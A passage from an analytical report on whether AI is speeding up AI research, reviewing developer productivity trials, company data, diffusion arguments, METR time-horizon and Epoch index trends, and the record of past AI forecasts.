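| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 1.47 times | 35 times |

Doubling a team would hardly distinguish a severe bottleneck from none, because output would rise 1.33-fold in one case and 1.47-fold in the other, and research output is too noisy for that difference to show. Making the team a hundred times larger would make the difference obvious. The cheapest option on the list is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both, but this has the same weakness as doubling a team, and the answers would be guesses.

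One small test is evidence for a bottleneck. In July 2026 METR reported on AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding them at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain. The agents' results came from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

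Laboratories could find out whether gains depend on scale by testing new algorithms on training runs of several sizes. If improvements found in small runs work equally well in large ones, experiments can stay small and a fixed stock of chips matters less. If most improvements disappear at full size or appear only there, Gundlach and colleagues' result applies to current research too, and *r* on fixed hardware is probably well below the published estimates. Ho and Whitfill also want experiments that separate better algorithms from better training data, because an explosion is less likely if most past progress came from data. They admit that a test at the frontier takes as much computing power as training a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

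Those companies also have the rest of the data. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring them to report how they divide R&D spending and how fast their algorithms improve. One of them, OpenAI, has already made a change almost as large as the experiment in the table. It said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This was not a controlled trial, and the share may have started close to zero. But if OpenAI published how much faster its algorithms improved over the same months, outsiders would have better evidence about the bottleneck than a decade of staff counts and chip prices can provide.

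## Trials and field data on whether AI speeds up real work

AI companies publish little about how fast their own research moves. Outside researchers have studied ordinary programming much more closely, and there has been one large trial in a biology laboratory. Most of these studies measure a single step, such as writing code. A gain at one step contributes to rapid progress only if finished products also come faster, and the steps that AI doesn't speed up can prevent that.

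### Trials with programmers

In a randomised trial, chance decides which people or tasks get AI, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two early trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as programmers type. In one, programmers with the tool were 55.8 per cent more productive at a set task, writing a small web server. The other covered 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs. Those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

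METR studied harder work in 2025 and got a very different result. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they already knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether to allow AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval, 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers thought it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, which are long out of date, and to experts working on code they knew thoroughly. The mistaken self-assessments matter more now, because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of their own gains.

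METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4 per cent less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gains, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining.

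One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take 4 hours with or without AI, and one of these 20-hour tasks. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32 per cent. If the developer leaves the 20-hour task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated speed-ups of 5 to 25 per cent, depending on the task and the developer. It deliberately used values that leaned high, to test how much the missing tasks might matter. METR believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

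Trials that compare work done with and without AI are least reliable when AI helps most, because that is when people refuse to work without it. A small measured gain from late 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the real gain was small.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Programming is unusually easy for AI to help with because it happens entirely on a computer. The trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested physical work. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 and the internet, and half had only the internet.

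Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the difference wouldn't have been statistically significant.

The results for the separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gives an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with no benefit or a large one.

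In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored most expert virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving. If that ability had carried over fully to hands-on lab work, the trial's AI group should have done far better than it did. Novices may not know what to ask, and good advice doesn't give them manual skill. But no comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared, and newer models might guide novices much better. The trial also didn't measure how much AI helps trained biologists, who are more likely to speed up research.

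### Direct tests of AI research

Software engineers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of AI programming, uses only automatic tests, with no human review. In March 2026, METR reported that people who maintain some of the projects in the benchmark had reviewed AI-written changes that passed those tests. They would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting some human-written changes.

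Those changes came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Unlike human engineers, the agents also had no chance to respond to comments. The result is good evidence that test scores overstate useful output, but weak evidence of how much review today's agents need.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on something closer to real research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected the results in both case studies. A repeat of one with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and people who have already answered a question may judge someone else's answer harshly. Still, the study tested complete projects,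 which a software-driven intelligence explosion would require.

AI does better on separate parts of research. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that produced a paper good enough to pass peer review at a workshop of a top machine-learning conference. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but mostly fail at complex debugging. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 had only matched people.

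AI seems to do best where a computer can score the answer and worst where someone has to notice that a result looks wrong. If so, judgement is currently the bottleneck in AI research. The rise from 50 to 64 per cent suggests the bottleneck could be temporary, though Anthropic was assessing its own product.

### From code to finished software

Companies have much more data than any trial, but they rarely choose at random who uses AI. Enthusiasts start first and use it most, and they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

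*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), by three Microsoft researchers, studied engineers who took up AI agents in the first full week of January 2026. The researchers used colleagues who never tried the agents to estimate how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Adopters merged about 24 per cent more pull requests than that estimate, with an interval of 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a drop small enough to be chance. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no effect.

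The researchers couldn't rule out that the adopters happened to be on busier projects, and they acknowledge that Microsoft sells AI tools. The engineers already had older AI tools, so 24 per cent is the gain from switching to agents, not the whole gain from AI.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single firm. It tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of pull requests within a year, and the company put no limit on their use of AI. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times the baseline.

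AI may not have caused all of this gain. The researchers' main estimate fell to 1.46-fold when they compared each developer's change with that of colleagues in the same months. Two stricter methods gave gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice, because they treat the company's rapid rise in early 2026 as something that would have happened anyway. That is plausible, but the estimates still vary widely.

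The increase doesn't look like a trick to meet the target. Pull requests got larger, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was also cheap, since by April 2026 the company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $19 per pull request.

The extra work piled up in review. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers commented less and increasingly just clicked "approve".

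Review might have slowed the whole company down if only humans had done it. The company eased this bottleneck by giving much of the review to AI, and the share of changes that engineers later had to undo did not rise. This is encouraging, but a faulty change can do damage even if no one undoes it.

Data from other firms are less reassuring. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Faros AI, which sells tools for monitoring engineering teams, tracked 22,000 developers and found that individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster. Faros has a commercial interest in such problems, so independent researchers should check its findings. But its data include incidents, which He and colleagues could not measure.

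Even a merged pull request is only an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared AI's effect on several stages of software production in work that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

Suppose each release needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as design and testing, and AI speeds up only the coding. A 180 per cent increase in coding speed would then make releases 30 per cent more frequent if coding was originally about 36 per cent of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would make releases only 56 per cent more frequent. This calculation is rough because 180 per cent is the highest figure for coding and may not describe the same developers as the 30 per cent figure for releases.

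The gap may have other explanations. Developers may be writing code that was never worth writing by hand, or building larger releases that take longer to appear. People also have limited time to try new software, which could explain the lack of extra downloads.

### The wider economy

Outside software, most firms have barely started using AI. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they use it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach half. Firms may get there sooner, because new technologies often spread faster in the middle of their growth than at the start. But a firm counts as a user even if just one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, so the share doesn't measure how much firms use AI.

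Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, which is less than half a per cent a year.

The survey is strong evidence that AI had not yet transformed the typical firm. But an executive could easily miss a small gain, and the three years include a long period when the tools were much worse. The survey also doesn't show why AI had not had a larger effect, because executives would give the same answer whether their firm hardly used AI or used it heavily but was held back by something else.

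### What AI companies report about themselves

The AI companies, which are the heaviest users, report very different figures. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Google says AI writes 75 per cent of its new code. Anthropic also says the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August, though it used its own models to make the ratings.

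The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. If engineers spend a fifth of their time typing code and AI does three-quarters of that typing, they save at most 15 per cent of their time. The share of research work that AI does is a better measure, but companies can raise it by delegating the easy parts first.

Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, tried to estimate the effect on research output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, researchers' total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

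Surprisingly, the answer hardly depends on σ. If σ is 0.5, extra code is worth little without other work to go with it, so researchers shift their time away from coding. To merge eight times as much code, they must then write it 23 times as fast, which frees up enough time for other work that their output still rises 2.75-fold. If σ is 2, they spend most of their time coding, write code only about five times as fast as before, and their output rises 2.9-fold.

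The line count is the weak point, because developers in METR's first trial wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The right-hand column of the table adjusts for this, and for AI helping more with unimportant code than with important code. The last row uses an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which gives labour slightly more weight than computing power in overall progress.

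| Increase at Anthropic since 2021–24 | All lines equally useful | Wordier code, and more help with unimportant code |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged | 8-fold | 8-fold |
| Code after adjusting for wordiness | 8-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Output per researcher | 2.8-fold | 1.8- to 2.1-fold |
| Overall pace of research, with no extra computing power | 1.8-fold | 1.4- to 1.5-fold |

Kwa's best guess is a roughly 2.5-fold increase in output per researcher, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His calculation assumes that researchers choose their tasks sensibly, but they may write too much code simply because it has become fun.

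Anthropic has reported huge increases in code, but in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview it concluded that AI had fallen "well short" of a sustained doubling of the company's overall pace of progress. The table helps explain how both can be true. Anthropic said the acceleration was mostly in engineering rather than research judgement, which fits what Kirgis and colleagues found. It hasn't published its method, and the conclusion may already be out of date because its August figure of 26 per cent is more recent. By Kwa's estimate, though, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much to double the overall pace.

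Engineers in the Anthropic survey that Cunningham and colleagues used claimed a fourfold gain. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers elsewhere about speed and value separately. The median worker claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. For example, an AI might build a researcher an elaborate data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard might not matter much to the project.

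Even the lower figures may be too high. The respondents said that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a time when it was slowing down experienced developers in METR's trial. METR's own employees, who know about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR was able to inspect the public work of two people who had claimed at least tenfold gains, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

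The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI research is accelerating much. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he looks at how OpenAI's successive models do on real research tasks from inside the company and reads the results as flat. OpenAI's own tests partly support him. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

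Naam and Anthropic could both be right. A company can give AI more and more routine work even if AI still can't do the hardest tasks. But if those tasks hold up everything else, AI's share of the work could keep rising for a long time with little effect on the pace of research. A better measure of progress is how often AI succeeds at the tasks that researchers currently find hardest to delegate.

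### The argument from slow diffusion

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that adoption will limit the pace of change. They separate inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and spreading those products through society. Each stage has its own speed, and they argue that the speed of the last depends on how fast people, organisations and institutions can change. They therefore expect the effects of AI to take decades.

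Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why AI is slow to change real work. Where mistakes can kill, people rightly demand a lot of evidence before they trust a new system. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Organisations also have to rearrange their work to benefit, as factories did with electricity. And headline adoption figures can overstate how much people use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

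People who hold this worry give a mechanism, a rough size and a timescale for it, and change faster than they expect would refute it. The Census figures and the survey of executives support the worry so far.

One reply is that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies because it runs on computers that people already own. In less than a year, the company that He and colleagues studied went from using AI occasionally to having it write about 90 per cent of pull requests. But that company makes software and was unusually keen to use AI. A hospital has to follow licensing rules, work with old records and protect patients, and a better model doesn't remove those constraints.

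The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks that sufficiently capable AI could join the economy as skilled, enterprising immigrants do, quickly and without waiting for anyone to redesign it around them. An AI that could learn a job as a new colleague does would avoid much of the reorganisation that slows other technologies, but it would still face obstacles such as licensing, which often delays immigrant surgeons for years. Byrnes also assumes AI much more capable than the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, so his argument applies better to the eventual speed of adoption than to the next few years.

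The most important reply is that AI research hardly depends on diffusion, because AI companies are the first users of their own systems and the feedback loop needs only the narrow skills that improve AI. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI will still need real-world experience to get good at many tasks, which it can gain only as fast as people allow. That seems right for medicine or management, but less convincing for mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where computers can provide the feedback.

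Like Jones's weak links, slow diffusion may delay the benefits of AI more than the dangers. Someone who wants to misuse AI doesn't need a hospital's approval, for example. Chan and colleagues also point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time.

### Slow adoption or a lasting bottleneck?

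So far we see a lot more code, somewhat more software and little effect on the economy. Either slow adoption or a lasting bottleneck would produce this pattern. Slow adoption delays progress only until people learn to use the technology, while a lasting bottleneck could limit how far progress goes.

If the problem is slow adoption rather than a bottleneck, the gains of people who use AI should keep growing with practice. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the gain was about 1.5-fold three months after a developer started using AI and 2-fold after nine. AI also raised output by 44 per cent in code started since 2022 but by only about 12 per cent in older code, which suggests that some of the drag will disappear as companies replace old systems. Both results favour slow adoption, but they are based on counts of pull requests, which would not reveal a bottleneck later in the process.

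New companies would be a better test, because they have no old code or habits to change. If firms founded around AI agents release far more useful software per person than similar firms founded a few years earlier, established companies are probably just slow to adapt. If the new firms also write several times as much code but release only slightly more useful software, the bottleneck is in the work itself.

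A large company could get an answer sooner by giving a new model to a random half of the teams that already use AI heavily, while the other half keep the old one for six months. Because both groups are experienced, slow adoption couldn't explain a disappointing result. If the teams with the new model finished more products that customers use, capability was still the limit, but if they produced only more code, the limit was something else.

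Researchers can also track over time the gap that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found. If coding is about 36 per cent of the work and AI never helps with the rest, releases can't rise more than 56 per cent above their old level, however good the models get. A rise well beyond that limit would show that AI, or the people using it, had started to speed up the rest of the work. If releases level off below the limit for several years, while coding keeps getting faster and firms keep using AI heavily, that would be strong evidence of a lasting bottleneck.

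## AI capability trends and the record of forecasts

Studies of adoption take years, but AI companies release new models every few weeks, and researchers soon test them. Test scores could therefore give an early sign of an obstruction, though only after it has affected released models. A chip shortage that began this month would hardly change the score of a model trained last spring. Scores might not reveal the shortage in later models either, if better algorithms made up for it or the tests were too easy to distinguish the best models.

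### Time horizons and the capabilities index

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI model's time horizon. METR uses about a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures their length in skilled people's working time. Professionals attempt most of the tasks. METR then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to its success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

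The table gives the time horizons of some leading models and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first four time horizons are from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026). The last is from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a news report for it.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Index score |
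|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 155 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | 166 |

METR updated its estimates in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal, the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, down from seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

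Epoch AI finds that the record score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by about 6 points a year. The index and the time horizon agree fairly well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on the index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. At 14 points a year, this time horizon would double every 4.3 months.

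Epoch also published a projection, fitting a line to the record-setting models up to June 2026 and extending it to January 2027. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 per cent range of 162 to 170.8. OpenAI began releasing Astra that day, and it scored 166, according to Epoch's Jaeho Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Yet in late August the same data could have looked like a plateau, because no model had beaten the June record in 11 weeks.

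The index can reveal a large slowdown but not a small one. If the record had started rising at half the usual rate in June, a new record-holder's score would have fallen below Epoch's range after about six months. A 10% fall in the rate could go unnoticed for years.

Progress inside Anthropic may be faster than the public record suggests. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

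There are several reasons to be careful with this result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the change.

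METR also looked for obstructions and saw no evidence of one that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### What the tests can miss

METR warns on its tracker that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it used until this autumn. To measure an AI model, METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that its 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the longest task in a test takes 16 hours, models with true time horizons of 100 and 1,000 hours would both solve nearly all the tasks. A high score on such a test therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and barely helps to distinguish progress that stops at 100 hours from progress that continues to 1,000.

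The November update added much longer tasks, which helps, although METR had to estimate how long people would need for them. It also added tasks that require judgement, and models did poorly on them. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

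Critics had long complained about this gap. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks were contrived and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work. It also says that the people it timed were new to each project, so a task it rates at two hours might take someone who knows the code much less time.

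Naam compares the test results with success rates on real research tasks inside two companies. He estimates the time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate to be about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Differences in how well people knew the code might account for a factor of ten.

He also thinks that progress on real tasks is much slower. Whether it is depends on the success rate we require. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the time horizon at that low success rate more than doubled in seven months, unless researchers had started giving them easier tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam finds much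 slower growth. A bottleneck in judgement or reliability would probably appear in figures like these before it appeared on METR's chart.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does. Progress between 2024 and 2026 looks linear on Epoch's index but exponential when measured in hours, so we can't infer from the shape of either line whether AI is "taking off" or "hitting a wall". It is safer to ask which tasks AI can do, how reliably, and by when.

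### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth towards a ceiling often follows an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, which starts out almost exactly exponential and then levels off. The table compares a time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every four months with two logistic curves that start at nearly the same rate but have ceilings of 1,000 hours and 100 hours.

| Months | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
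|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 32 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After 16 months the three curves differ by at most 13 per cent. Even after two years, when one curve is more than a third of the way to its ceiling, an error as large as the one for Claude Opus 4.6 would make 39 hours indistinguishable from 64. METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It has seen no sign of slowing, and when only the early part of the curve is available, small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

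A good exponential fit is evidence against a ceiling near the present level, but it is almost no evidence for or against a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher.

The doubling time would distinguish the curves. With a ceiling of 100 hours, going from 1 hour to 2 takes about four months, going from 16 to 32 takes five, and going from 32 to 64 takes nearly eight. Several well-measured doublings in a row, each slower than the last, would be good evidence of a ceiling. So far METR's doubling times have become shorter.

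A ceiling is also easier to predict when its cause is known. Engineers in 2001 could calculate roughly where heat would end the rise in clock speeds, but nobody has a calculation like that for time horizons. A long exponential trend can also consist of several S-curves, if a new method takes over whenever an old one levels off. In that case, whether another method takes over matters more than when the current one levels off.

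### Predicted walls

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus*. He argued that making neural networks larger might already be bringing diminishing returns, and that AI would have to combine them with the explicit symbols and rules of earlier systems. He gave no date or test score that would show he was wrong.

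Progress continued after that. GPT-4 came out a year later and scored 126 on Epoch's index, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Larger training runs contributed a great deal. But today's systems also use calculators, search engines and programs that check their code, and Marcus counts such additions as support for the second half of his argument. Without a threshold, it is hard to say how much credit he deserves.

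A narrower prediction followed in November 2024, when *The Information*, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than they had hoped from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's next big model, which according to these reports had disappointed people inside the company, came out in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 138, five points below o1, a reasoning model released ten weeks earlier.

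If the record had kept rising at the rate for models without reasoning, it would have reached about 144 by June 2026 instead of 162. The reports were right that pretraining alone was becoming disappointing, though GPT-4.5 was two points above the trend for models of its kind. Anyone who took them as a forecast for AI in general was wrong, because developers were already moving to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

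This change of method may not have helped everywhere. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures and found it in three, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Better evidence about pretraining may be coming. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how its pretraining had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same.

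The third prediction was that data would run out. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because filtered web text was more useful than they had assumed, and partly because developers could train on the same text several times. By late 2026 a shortage of text has not stopped progress, though developers now rely heavily on data that AI systems produce. The first forecast was wrong, but the second has barely been tested. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to fall behind in 2028, which is well within the second forecast's range.

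In the last two cases, people identified a real difficulty with one way of making progress, and developers found another way or more of what they needed. That can take a long time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks can't learn certain easy patterns, and their result helped turn researchers away from neural networks for more than a decade. Networks with more layers can learn them, but a practical method of training such networks didn't become widely known until 1986.

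### Predicted speed

Optimists have made more precise predictions than pessimists, and many have failed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than sixty years later, they still can't.

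In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whenever that was made. If predictions made decades apart all give roughly the same waiting time, the people making them probably aren't learning much from the evidence.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted a million robotaxis by the following year. Neither happened. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, and by spring 2025 was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week in a handful of cities. So the technology was possible, but predictions that driverless cars would be everywhere by about 2020 were too early by a decade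 or so.

Most of the delay came from the reliability that driving requires. If a system fails at random, at a constant rate, and has a 50 per cent chance of getting through 16 hours of work, it can work for only about 14 minutes before its chance of having failed exceeds 1 per cent. So a long 50 per cent time horizon is poor evidence that AI can do dangerous work without supervision. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of task, including self-driving, and found similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

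*AI 2027* is the best-known recent prediction of rapid AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario in April 2025. It has AI taking over programming at a leading company by March 2027 and superintelligence following by the end of that year. In February 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that the quantifiable measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. If the 65 per cent pace applied to the whole period, the 23 months from publication to automated programming would become 35, moving the date to about March 2028.

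Since then, Naam has found that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times as long as those AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google. Thezvi, however, thinks the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic puts AI research several months ahead of the scenario. They could both be right, since Naam is measuring what AI can do reliably and METR was measuring how fast test scores rise.

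Recent errors in forecasting AI test scores have mostly been underestimates. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, she had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this was much too conservative. Astra's time horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, is at the top of her range, though METR measured it on a different set of tasks. Thezvi notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

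Professional forecasters made a similar mistake earlier. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

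This doesn't show that the same forecasters are too cautious about everything. The new training methods work best in mathematics because its answers are easy to check. A forecaster could be far too pessimistic about a mathematics contest and still be right that hospitals will change slowly.

### Current forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will reach a very high level still differ by decades. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes research projects that take people months. In July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in 2028 and the first general AI in 2032. AI experts and superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in spring 2026 gave much later dates. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small pilot study from 2025, was instead about whether AI progress would triple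 in speed. It measured progress by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes months-long AI research projects | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if before 2100 |
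| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| METR's pilot, experts | AI progress three times as fast as in 2018–24, by 2029 | 20% chance |
| METR's pilot, superforecasters | The same | 8% chance |

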